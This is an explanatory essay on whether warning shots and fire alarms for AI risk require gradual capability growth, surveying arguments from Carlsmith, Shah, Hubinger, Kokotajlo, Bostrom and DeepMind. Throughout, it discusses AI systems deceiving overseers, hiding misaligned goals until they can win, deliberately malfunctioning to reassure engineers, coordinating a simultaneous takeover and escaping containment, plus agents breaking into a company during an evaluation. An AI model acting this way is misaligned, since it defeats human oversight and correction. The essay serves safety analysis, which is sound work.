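# Do warning shots and fire alarms for AI risk require gradual capability growth?

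## What counts as a warning shot, a fire alarm and gradual growth

In debates about AI risk, a warning shot is a visible, recoverable failure of an AI system that gives evidence of a much larger danger. Many people who expect the arrival of very capable AI to go well are counting on such failures. They expect some system to lie, steal or escape its containment while it is still weak enough to stop. Alarmed governments and developers would then fix the fault or slow down before anyone builds a system that nobody can stop.

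That expectation may depend on how AI capability grows. If capability grows gradually, there should be a period when systems are dangerous enough to frighten people but too weak to do permanent damage. A sudden jump could skip that period.

Learning from early failures works only if the failures happen, people notice them and understand what they are, and there is still time to act. The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which argues against waiting for such events, lists eight conditions an event must meet to prompt effective action. It must be likely, and it must come while prevention is still possible. People must feel it viscerally, all at once, and as a surprise. They must blame AI for it and turn against further development, though they could just as easily call for more AI to defend themselves. Someone must also have a workable policy ready. Gradual growth helps with the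 timing but reduces the surprise, because people can get used to failures that become slightly worse each year.

Early warnings are more useful than late ones. Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, that early failures are easier to control and give people more time to work out what they mean. If highly capable systems follow the first serious warning within a few months, researchers and policymakers have little chance to take it into account.

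### Evidence and permission

Writers often use "fire alarm" as another name for a warning shot, but the term originally meant something different. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* traces it to a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Grace (2021) restates his idea of a fire alarm as a development in AI that would make it common knowledge that alarm is socially acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too.

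A building's fire alarm is rather weak evidence of fire, since most alarms are false, but people leave anyway because nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment in which students in groups mostly sat still while smoke filled the room. So a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to act on evidence of danger, such as the evidence a warning shot provides. The two also tend to concern different things. AISafety.info notes that fire alarms are about AI reaching a high level of ability and typically involve no damage or misbehaviour.

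A warning shot and a fire alarm can each happen without the other. Suppose a model tries to copy itself out of a laboratory, engineers catch it, and the rest of the industry blames a bug in one company's software. That is a warning shot but not a fire alarm. Now suppose researchers have agreed for years that some feat of reasoning would mean AGI was close, and a well-behaved model performs it. If everyone then accepts that it is time to act, that is a fire alarm without a warning shot, because nothing has gone wrong.

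AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists several rough parallels from other technologies. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, harmed nobody in 1997, but opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Mad cow disease had reached people shortly before, and AI Impacts attributes the rise to both, so Dolly's share is unknown. COVID-19 killed millions and may have started with a laboratory leak. AI Impacts found some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research afterwards, but no significant change of policy. It cites an essay by Nate Soares for this, which is hardly a neutral source because Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues that warning shots will probably change little.

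### How bad does it have to be?

Writers share a general idea of a warning shot but disagree about how serious an event must be to count as one. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Warning shot* gives the strictest definition, a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Under this definition, a catastrophe that didn't raise concern would not count. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes a disaster, but a limited one that would serve as a "Chernobyl moment" for AGI. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* describes a broad usage that covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, including an escape attempt that engineers detect before it does any harm.

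Three AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, Daniel Kokotajlo and Rohin Shah, discussed warning shots at length and found that much of their disagreement about the future came from differences over what counts as one. Hubinger requires a deployed model to cause obvious harm in the real world. He excludes laboratory findings, comparing them to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory rather than having Chernobyl to point to. Kokotajlo had been thinking of an event in which someone dies or millions of dollars are lost. He expected plenty of evidence of danger in any case, and wanted a warning shot to be able to alarm people whom that evidence had not moved.

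Shah sets a lower bar. He counts anything that could create a consensus among experts, because he thinks politicians will follow that consensus if someone can also explain the danger simply. Findings from training and testing can create such a consensus. He even counted it as a minor warning shot when an agent in a boat-racing video game learned to collect points without finishing the race. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Kokotajlo replied that "shot" suggests real danger and that "canary" or "wake-up call" might fit better, though he moved some way towards Shah's usage.

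Carlsmith defines a warning shot as misaligned power-seeking that people see and correct in comparatively weak systems, and he sets no minimum amount of harm. "Misaligned" means that the system is pursuing something its designers did not intend, and "power-seeking" includes lying to overseers, breaking out of containment and acquiring resources without authorisation. The systems must still be aware enough of their situation to plan. Behaviour that researchers deliberately provoke in a controlled environment also counts.

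The estimated probability of a warning shot depends heavily on how serious an event must be to count as one. Shah gave estimates for four levels of severity, assuming that capabilities grow without jumps and that nobody has solved the underlying problem by the time AI systems able to do the damage in question are doing a significant amount of work. He gave a 95% probability to deception that mainly damages trust in a company, such as an assistant falsely claiming that it cannot use a scheduling tool. He gave 90% to conduct comparable to a crime, such as an AI system embezzling from the company it runs, and 60% to a major event, such as a system blowing up a building while hiding its plan from everyone. He gave 20% to an AI system trying and failing to take over the world.

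Kokotajlo called the top of this scale a "strong" warning shot and everything below it "weak". The division mattered to him because he expected weak warnings to produce only a moderate increase in caution, while Shah thought they could produce a major one. There is some historical support for Shah's view, because the harm an event does is a poor predictor of how strongly people react. AI Impacts records that the radiation released at Three Mile Island in 1979 did harm too small to measure, and that no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. However, regulation was already tightening before the accident, and utilities had cancelled many planned plants.

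It is not always clear whether a real incident meets a definition. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm was real, but the agents were taking part in an evaluation, so it is unclear whether they were "deployed" in Hubinger's sense. Laboratory evidence is weakened by evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

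Some recent work replaces the single threshold with a scale. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) worry that without an agreed definition, people will raise false alarms over small incidents and miss the early signs of large ones. They therefore separate "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience short of a national-level event, from worse losses of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises their two upper bands. "Bounded" loss of control is severe and difficult to contain, though containment is still possible, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, also has a scale of severity levels. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the scale's designers, explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what has happened. This distinction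 matters most for a warning shot, because an irreversible event may be of no use to anyone as a warning, even if it is visible and convincing.

### What "gradual" can mean

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the passage from AI of roughly present ability to AI far more capable than people. Arguments about whether it will be gradual often run several questions together, and Carlsmith pulls them apart into five kinds of takeoff:

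- **Fast:** the passage takes very little time.
- **Discontinuous:** it goes much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- **Concentrated:** it leaves one actor or group, perhaps an AI system itself, with far more powerful AI than anyone else has.
- **Intelligence explosion:** AI speeds up AI research, and the feedback makes capability grow explosively for at least a while.
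- **Recursive self-improvement:** one particular system improves itself, then uses its new ability to improve itself again, and so on.

Any of these can occur without some of the others. Feedback can fade before it produces explosive growth, and several companies can go through a fast takeoff at the same time. A discontinuity could skip the moderately capable systems whose failures would have served as warnings. A fast but continuous takeoff would still include those systems, but it would leave less time to learn from them. If takeoff is concentrated, the failures may happen inside one organisation and never become known outside it.

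Gradual growth, in the sense that matters for the first of these threats, is growth without large jumps above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a score has been rising by two points a year and a single new system adds twenty, that is a discontinuity of about ten years. Growth can therefore be fast and still gradual, as long as new systems stay close to the existing trend.

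The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, because it can be continuous and still very steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and less than another year to go well beyond human ability. Some people had been calling that a slow takeoff, but it would be moderate on the scale in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. As AI Impacts describes that scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

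Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a numerical test for slow takeoff in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year period before the first two-year period in which it doubles. Output that doubles in *T* years grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, or about 9% for eight years, 19% for four, 41% for two and 100% for one. The world economy now grows by something like 3% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this kind of growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising along a single curve, "continuous, but fast".

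The test is flawed as a way to predict warnings because it measures output, and AI can improve smoothly for a long time before this has much effect on output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. In an invented example, the AI part begins at 1 and grows fivefold every year, while the rest begins at 100 and grows by 3% a year. The first one-year period in which total output doubles starts a little after year 2, but output rose by only about half in the four years before that. This takeoff fails Christiano's test and counts as fast, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate. Yudkowsky mainly expects a more extreme case, in which the economy grows by around 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. To track ability more directly, researchers use measures such as a model's time horizon, which is the length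 of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The claim that warnings depend on gradual growth could mean three things. Gradual growth might be *necessary* for warnings, so that a jump would rule them out. It might be *sufficient*, so that warnings are bound to come if there is no jump. Or it might only make them *more likely*. The optimistic plan relies mostly on sufficiency, and often on the stronger claim that warnings will also bring an adequate response. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who in 2020 expected that if progress is quite gradual, people should notice a real problem "well before the point where it's catastrophic". Carlsmith thinks relying on this is overoptimistic, partly because people can recognise a problem without solving it.

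Shah held that if no warnings come, the reason is probably a discontinuity. Even people who study these claims can easily confuse this with the claim that gradual growth probably brings warnings, which does not follow from it. If the chance of a jump is 60%, a jump always removes warnings, and gradual growth brings them only half the time, then the chance of no warning is 60% plus 20%, or 80%. A jump accounts for three quarters of that, so Shah's claim is true even though gradual growth is as likely as not to bring warnings. Kokotajlo, who thought jumps fairly likely, said he might accept Shah's claim for roughly that reason, but he still denied that an absence of warnings would *have* to mean a jump.

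People in the field hold four views on this question. One is that gradual growth produces warnings because clumsy systems fail visibly before competent ones exist, and that a sudden jump in capability would remove those warnings.

A second group of writers expects capable systems to hide their intentions until they can win, even if capabilities grow slowly. They fear deceptive alignment, in which a system with goals of its own behaves well because it expects people to watch or correct it. This ends in a treacherous turn, in which the system acts against its overseers once it is strong enough to expect success. Hubinger adds that the AI systems in use may all turn at once if they are homogeneous, that is, much alike, especially in whether they are aligned.

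Yudkowsky thinks people will accept no signal short of AGI itself as a fire alarm, however quickly or slowly capabilities grow. This leaves open whether warning shots will occur. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for his and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes that as not easy to predict.

The remaining view is that warnings can come even when growth is fast, because a system's abilities do not all appear at once. A precursor capability, which appears before a dangerous ability, can be a sign that the dangerous one is coming. This is the only one of the four views in which gradual growth is not necessary.

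## The case that gradual growth brings warnings and a jump removes them

If AI abilities grow gradually, the argument goes, systems that try to deceive careful overseers and do it badly should appear before systems that can deceive them for months. Overseers will catch the early systems, and people will learn what to expect from better ones.

Garfinkel gave an optimistic version of this argument in a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), and Carlsmith quotes the main passage. Garfinkel expected an early sign, which might be a system whose goals visibly differed from what its designers wanted, or one that failed in a strange new way under conditions its training had not covered. People would then "presumably or hopefully" stop building systems that keep failing like this, and they would have time to work on a solution. Only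 the early sign is a prediction about AI, since the later steps, which Garfinkel qualified with "hopefully", depend on how people behave.

Christiano's version concerns AI research itself. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), his position in 2018 was that AI will speed up AI development slightly before it does so modestly, and modestly before it does so dramatically. He expected developers to deploy each improvement and people to see its effects before the next major advance. The same review attributes to Davidson the related expectation that weaker systems will transform the world before AGI arrives and provide warning signs along the way.

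Both expectations depend on companies deploying what they build. The review also raises the possibility that AI speeds up research inside the laboratories before it has much effect on the economy. The weak systems would still exist in that case, but only the staff of a few companies would see them fail.

### Why overseers catch weaker systems

Carlsmith thinks weaker systems are easier to correct. If a system tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, the laboratory can notice and shut it down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is much harder to get rid of. He also thinks weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where someone will correct them, because predicting what overseers will notice takes some strategic skill. He compares early deception to the lies of children, which adults easily spot.

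Carlsmith also expects researchers to put a lot of effort into provoking misaligned power-seeking in environments they are confident they can control. This makes warnings more likely than if everyone waited for an accident.

However, a system can be too weak to give a useful warning. Deceptive alignment, for example, requires some understanding of itself, the people overseeing it and the difference between a test and real use. Carlsmith doesn't think that false information from the language model GPT-3 counts as a warning of deceptive alignment. So there is a limited stage in which systems are sophisticated enough for their misbehaviour to be a useful warning and still clumsy enough for people to catch them. The argument holds only if capability doesn't skip this stage.

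Most failures during this stage may never reach the public. Carlsmith points out that a system is not much use if it blatantly ignores its instructions, so even careless developers have little reason to deploy it. Many early failures should therefore turn up in laboratories. Shah would count these as warning shots, but Hubinger would not.

### Five ways deception could come to light

Shah made the most detailed case for this view in his discussion with Hubinger and Kokotajlo. Hubinger had argued that people were unlikely to get a warning shot for deceptive alignment, and Shah answered with five ways in which they might:

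- A system is too incompetent for anyone to call it aligned or misaligned, but it does something bad that makes it clear that more capable systems built the same way would deceive people.
- A misaligned system tries a deceptive plan, bungles it, and people catch it.
- A misaligned and competent system is about to lose its place to a new system, so it tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
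- A person convincingly demonstrates that a system is misaligned.
- Another AI system convincingly demonstrates it.

Shah accepted that one AI system is less likely to expose another if all the systems are much alike. He thought the other four routes would stay open unless there was a discontinuity. He put much of his probability on incompetent systems, bungled plans and demonstrations by people.

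A jump could close these routes by skipping the incompetent systems of the relevant kind, so the first deceptive plan might come from a system able to carry it out. Researchers would also have no weak deceptive system to study safely. Desperation is a partial exception, because a strong system might still act too early if it expected its developers to replace it.

Hubinger disputed most of the list. He argued that similar systems are less likely to fail if they all turn on people at once, and that a system facing replacement has less reason to gamble if its successor will probably share its goals. He didn't regard the first route as a demonstration of deception, and he thought a researcher's demonstration wouldn't count as a warning shot because the system would have caused no harm. His last two objections are about the definition of a warning shot, but if the first two are right, warnings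 would be rarer under any definition.

Shah replied that Hubinger had assumed a jump without calling it one. In Hubinger's scenario, AI systems taken together go from being barely able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a successful revolt. Shah thought the usual arguments against sudden jumps in a single system apply equally well to many systems taken together. Hubinger denied that his scenario needed a jump, because systems that can coordinate could wait for the best moment.

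Shah also pointed out that people constantly deceive each other, and everyone knows it, even though hardly any of them could take over the world. An argument that AI systems will never deceive anyone until they can take over should apply to people too, but it is plainly wrong about them. Kokotajlo answered that humans vary widely in ability, and that he would expect warnings from AI too if AI systems varied as widely. Shah thought AI systems would vary more than people, because developers train them further for very different tasks.

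The comparison with people gives more reason to expect some warnings than others. Embezzlers often steal before they have a perfect plan, but mutineers tend to keep quiet until they can take the ship, and Shah agreed that failed attempts to take over the world might never happen. His estimates therefore fall as the events become more serious, to 20% for a failed takeover. He offered little argument for that figure beyond saying that he thought such an attempt unlikely but was reluctant to give an extreme probability to anything so hard to predict. He also excluded cases in which one AI system stops another's takeover, because people would already have lost control by then.

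Shah's estimates would be somewhat lower if he didn't assume that the problem remains unsolved, since developers might solve it before any warning comes, or there might never have been a problem. He would also give lower figures for worlds that end in catastrophe, because a catastrophe is more likely without a warning. Kokotajlo believed that some people, perhaps including Christiano, were more hopeful than Shah about seeing a failed takeover first, though he wasn't sure he had understood Christiano correctly.

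### How the speed of growth changes the odds

Shah's estimates rule out a jump, but they make no assumption about how many months growth takes. A simple model with invented numbers shows why this could matter. Suppose that capability must double *g* times between the first visible failures and systems that could cause a catastrophe. Each doubling takes *d* months, and *r* visible failures happen per month. The expected number of warnings is then

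*N* = *r* × *g* × *d*

If failures happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of no warning is e^(−*N*). The table uses three doublings and an average of one failure every ten months. The last column gives the average time between the first warning and the point where catastrophe becomes possible, counting only the cases in which a warning comes.

| Growth | Length of the stage | Expected warnings | Chance of no warning | Time left after the first warning |
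|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months per doubling | 21 months | 2.1 | 12% | 14 months |
| 4 months per doubling | 12 months | 1.2 | 30% | 7 months |
| 1 month per doubling | 3 months | 0.3 | 74% | 1.6 months |
| Jump over all three doublings | none | 0 | 100% | none |

In the first three rows, growth has no jumps, yet the chance of no warning rises from 12% to 74%. A partial jump has the same effect as faster growth. The chance of no warning is 50% whether capability jumps over two of the three doublings and takes seven months to complete the other, or grows smoothly through all three in seven months.

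The results depend heavily on assuming a constant number of failures per month, which may be wrong because failures probably become more common as people use AI for more work. If each doubling instead brings an average of 0.7 failures, however long it takes, the chance of no warning is 12% at every speed, and only a jump can raise it. Fast growth still leaves less time to respond after the first warning, an average of two months at one month per doubling.

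Assuming independence probably overstates the chance of a warning. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems hide every failure and an even chance that they fail visibly twice as often as in the table. The expected number of warnings at seven months per doubling is still 2.1, but the chance of getting none rises from 12% to 51%. The 12% also depends on people seeing every failure. If they miss half of them, it rises to 35%.

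The same formula gives a rough estimate of how faster growth would change Shah's figures. If the stage lasted half as long as he had in mind, the chance of minor damage would fall from 95% to 78%, of acts comparable to crimes from 90% to 68%, of major damage from 60% to 37%, and of a failed takeover from 20% to 11%. The chance falls proportionally more for the more serious events, which are the most likely to alarm people who have ignored the evidence from laboratories.

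### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

A safety plan can depend on gradual growth even if it doesn't rely on a public accident as a warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. One of its core assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

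Under this assumption, the company's researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and find mistakes that only show up as capabilities improve. They can also prepare for the abilities they expect over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. Shah and colleagues admit that a large enough jump would defeat this approach. If developers went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

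Shah and colleagues say the plan can tolerate a sudden improvement as long as it doesn't take a model from complete inability to reliable success in one step. Such jumps must also be rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and confined to a narrow ability. If a model suddenly becomes excellent at one part of a dangerous task, its weakness at the other parts should still limit it.

Their evidence that overall ability grows gradually is fairly good. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and broad measures of AI performance have mostly risen smoothly with computation. They cite one project that predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computation. Another project's predictions of the effect of ten times more computation could be wrong by up to 20 percentage points. An error that large could be the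 difference between a model that usually fails at a task and one that often succeeds.

Individual tasks are less predictable. When Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step, they found only a few. GPT-3 did it on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 did it on a test designed to trip up language models. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training computation, and developers rarely increase computation that much from one model to the next.

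Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score a task. Suppose a model must get ten steps right in a row to receive any credit. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, its success on the whole task rises from about 11% to 35% and then to 90%. Scoring each step separately makes the improvement look much smoother. But this is limited comfort, as Shah and colleagues recognise, because people usually care about whether a model can complete the whole task. A break-in that fails at the ninth step may do little damage, and a modest improvement could make it succeed.

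The assumption also allows progress to be extremely fast in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that progress would look like a large jump by that measure. They would still call it continuous, because research effort would have jumped too. They propose having AI do more of the safety work as well, so that the effort spent on noticing and fixing problems grows along with the danger.

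That might work inside a company if its AI assistants are trustworthy. It would help legislators and the public much less, because they would still have only weeks or months to understand what had happened. The kind of continuity that Google DeepMind relies on is enough for its engineers to test one generation of models before building the next, but a public warning shot also requires calendar time.

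### Testing for the abilities that come first

Developers try to get warnings without waiting for accidents by testing for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursor, they assume they can safely make the model somewhat more capable before testing again. The distance between the precursor and the dangerous ability is sometimes called a "safety buffer". In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) found that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks discussed this idea explicitly. They thought that OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's depended on it implicitly.

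Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, doubt that the buffer will be there when developers need it. One reason is that developers may test too rarely. Suppose a company tests its models each time it quadruples their training computation, but doubling the computation is enough to get from the easier ability to the dangerous one. The company could find neither ability in one test and both in the next. More frequent testing would fix this, as long as the company knew how small the gap was. Scheduling tests by computation alone may not be enough, because better algorithms and improvements made after training can also take a model from the easier ability to the dangerous one.

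The other danger is that there is no warning period at all. The dangerous ability may arrive without the expected precursor, or at the same time as it, perhaps because a third improvement produces both. More frequent tests would not help much in either case. Both can happen even while overall capability rises smoothly, because a smooth average doesn't guarantee that a precursor will arrive before the dangerous ability.

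People can also discover abilities in an existing model. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. After another team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could make several. Nobody had trained a larger model, so a company watching only for increases in scale would have had no reason to test again. Shah and colleagues similarly worry that an outsider could find a technique that suddenly improves a model millions of people can already use.

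These problems matter most for misaligned systems. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, the developer can test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it. But a powerful misaligned system could cause a loss of control during training or while the company is using it internally. A test of the finished model may then come too late, so the warning has to come from an earlier, weaker model.

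Barnett and Thiergart call the assumptions behind this kind of forecasting "unjustifiable", while Shah and colleagues consider the evidence for approximate continuity relatively robust. They disagree less than this suggests, because the smooth trends are mostly averages over many tasks, while precursor testing works only if two particular abilities appear in the right order and far enough apart. Gradual growth in general ability makes this more likely but doesn't ensure it.

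### Whether people would stop

Someone still has to act when a test reveals a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to commit in advance to halting when this happens, and to resume only when they can make a principled case that continuing is safe. Without that commitment, Barnett and Thiergart expect commercial and political pressure for a quick, incomplete fix. Developers could also argue that the science of testing is too immature to justify stopping.

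Garfinkel had hoped in 2020 that people would not "plough ahead" with systems that kept failing. He explained what this might depend on in *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), a Hear This Idea podcast interview he gave as acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Nobody wants to release a system that will do things they don't want, so he thought companies would use good ways to recognise unsafe systems if researchers developed them soon enough. He found it hard to imagine a company releasing a product that it believed had a 50% chance of killing everyone, even if a competitor was about to do the same. He thought two companies in that position would probably want their government to stop them both.

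Garfinkel found it much easier to imagine people ignoring a small risk, such as a 0.25% chance that a new system had a security flaw that would cause a major catastrophe. Competition was already affecting decisions in 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot with its Bing search engine and Alphabet hurried to respond with its own. He thought both companies had moved faster than they would have without that pressure, even though the chatbots often made things up. Hear This Idea also records his view that rival countries would find it harder to stop than rival companies, because no higher authority can enforce an agreement between them.

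A warning shot has to raise people's estimates of the risk a lot. If a company puts the chance of disaster at 0.25% and an incident makes its estimate ten times higher, that estimate is still only 2.5%. Gradual growth could bring many such incidents, which might eventually persuade people, but each one also lets developers fix the visible fault and carry on. Carlsmith warns that some fixes will hide the problem. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect.

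He does think that frightening failures could produce a strong response. Companies might recall products, which they can decide to do quickly, and governments might pass laws or ban certain systems. His precedents include the decline of nuclear power after accidents and the restraint people have so far shown on human cloning. He expects this kind of correction to work better when capabilities rise fairly gradually. When growth is fast, a lead of a few months gives an actor a much larger advantage over its rivals, so stopping means giving up more.

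Climate change is Carlsmith's main example of a slow problem that warnings did not solve. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s. A scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions continued because many separate actors benefited from them. Carlsmith accepts that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause. But he thinks that even if every cautious developer knew the available systems were dangerous, less cautious ones might go on using them, and competition would pressure everyone else to follow.

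## The case that systems would hide until they can win, however slow the growth

Watching weak AI systems is useful only if they show how stronger ones will behave. A system that has a goal its developers would never allow has a reason to hide it until they can no longer stop the system. If AI systems learn to hide such goals before they do anything alarming, people could watch them improve slowly for decades and still get no warning.

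### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The idea of a treacherous turn comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI that becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation and remakes the world according to its own values.

Bostrom introduces the idea with a story in which growth is gradual and accidents are public. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators find that the AI made errors of judgement. Some people call for tighter regulation, while others want smarter systems with more common sense. Companies build these, accidents become less frequent, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better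 as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

The accidents in this story are warnings about incompetence. Making a system more capable fixes incompetence, but it is the wrong remedy for harmful goals. In Bostrom's words, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." He also expects people who predict disaster to have little credibility by this stage, because their earlier alarms will have been false and large industries will depend on the technology. Gradual growth could therefore make people less cautious.

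In Bostrom's story, researchers test a promising general system in private. In reality, the public has been using general-purpose language models since they were weak and unreliable. This helps because many more people have had a chance to see a general system misbehave.

Bostrom warns that a treacherous turn need not involve a system that behaves well in order to survive. An AI might accept being shut down if it expects its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even deliberately malfunction in a way that reassures them. The engineers who examined this apparent warning shot would think they had learned something important, and they would trust the next system more.

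A system might also have nothing to hide at first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by answering questions helpfully, having a delightful personality and making money. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. No test could have found this plan earlier, because the system hadn't thought of it yet. The entry *Treacherous Turn* similarly describes a weak agent that cooperates because trade is the best way to get what it wants, and stops once it can take it by force.

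Good behaviour is hard to interpret if a misaligned system might be hiding its aims. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, and that an aligned system would pass a safety test 99% of the time. If a misaligned system would pass only half the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 5%. If it would also pass 99% of the time, the chance stays at 10%, however many such tests the system passes.

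The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) described some of Bostrom's reasoning in this part of the book as "interesting" and expected critics to see it as a weakness. One obvious complaint is that the treacherous turn fits any amount of good behaviour, so nothing a weak system does could refute it. That is a fair objection to anyone who treats good behaviour as a sign of danger, but Bostrom's argument needs only the weaker claim that good behaviour may stop being evidence of safety. The 10% in the example still has to be based on something else, such as evidence about how training shapes a system's goals.

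### Why similar systems could wait together

Bostrom's story is about a single AI. In 2020 Hubinger made a related argument about a world where many organisations use AI and its capabilities grow slowly and continuously. He expected the systems in that world to be homogeneous, mainly because of the economics of building them.

Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies and adapt them to different jobs. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to train their own. Some will still want to compete, such as governments that don't want to depend on another country's AI, but Hubinger expected them to copy a method that had already worked, since a failed training run would be very expensive. Developers will also use their AI systems to help build the next ones, and the new systems will probably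 be aligned or misaligned in the same way as the old. More reckless developers will enter later, when they can afford to, but by then their systems will be far behind the best ones.

Suppose the first advanced system is deceptive and its developers miss this during training. Most of the systems in use will then be deceptive too, and they will have similar goals. Hubinger thought such systems could coordinate easily. Each could wait for the best moment without the risk that a rival with different goals would act first, and then they could all defect at once in a way that people could not reverse. No lone system would fail early and give the others away.

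In a 2024 essay, *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes between one AI system being able to take over alone and several being able to do it together. He thinks the second case is harder to prevent, because people may come to rely on some powerful AI systems to restrain others. For example, a company might need an advanced AI to defend it against an AI hacker, or to supervise an AI assistant whose work its staff cannot follow. If the systems meant to restrain the others joined the takeover attempt, people might have no defence left.

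But the systems would have to be able to coordinate. Carlsmith points out that they might need ways of communicating that people cannot monitor or understand, which they might lack. He thinks that preventing coordination could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. Coordination would be much harder to prevent among systems that are far more capable and work in settings people don't understand.

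Several systems could also seek power at about the same time without coordinating. A war or natural disaster might prompt many of them to act by improving their chances of success. A visible attempt by one system would warn people, but it might also prompt other systems to act, either to join in or because they fear that people will tighten security if the attempt fails. Carlsmith thinks people have a better chance if the attempts are further apart. If one system escapes from a laboratory and another escapes six months later, people may have contained the first by then. They have much less chance if the escapes are a few days apart.

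Homogeneity can greatly reduce the chance of a visible blunder. Suppose there are 100 deceptive systems, and each has a 1% chance of giving itself away. The chance that at least one does is 63% if their blunders are independent, but only 1% if all 100 always behave identically.

Copies of the same model won't behave identically, though, because they work for different people and face different situations. If a million copies each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a revealing mistake, the chance of at least one would again be 63%. Homogeneity may make warnings rarer, but it should also make each one more informative, because a mistake by one copy would be evidence about all the others. Hubinger doubted that this would be enough, because he expected many organisations to copy existing methods even after someone had shown that those methods had safety problems.

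### Three abilities that grow smoothly

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks a deceptive system would probably give itself away in what he calls a "sordid stumble", because faking human values is harder than having them. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he also proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values sincerely if people teach it through interaction and experience as its intelligence approaches the human level. Much of his disagreement with Bostrom is about how long a misaligned system would remain too clumsy to hide its goals.

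Kokotajlo gave a reason to think this stage could be short or absent without any jump in capability. He offered it as an interpretation of Hubinger's argument, but it doesn't depend on the systems being alike. It has five steps:

1. An AI system needs different abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to judge whether it could take over now.
2. All three abilities improve gradually.
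3. The system becomes good at deceiving people and at judging its chances before it becomes able to take over.
4. Until it can win, it therefore knows that an attempt would fail, and it hides its intentions.
5. It makes its first attempt when it is likely to succeed, and the attempt probably does succeed.

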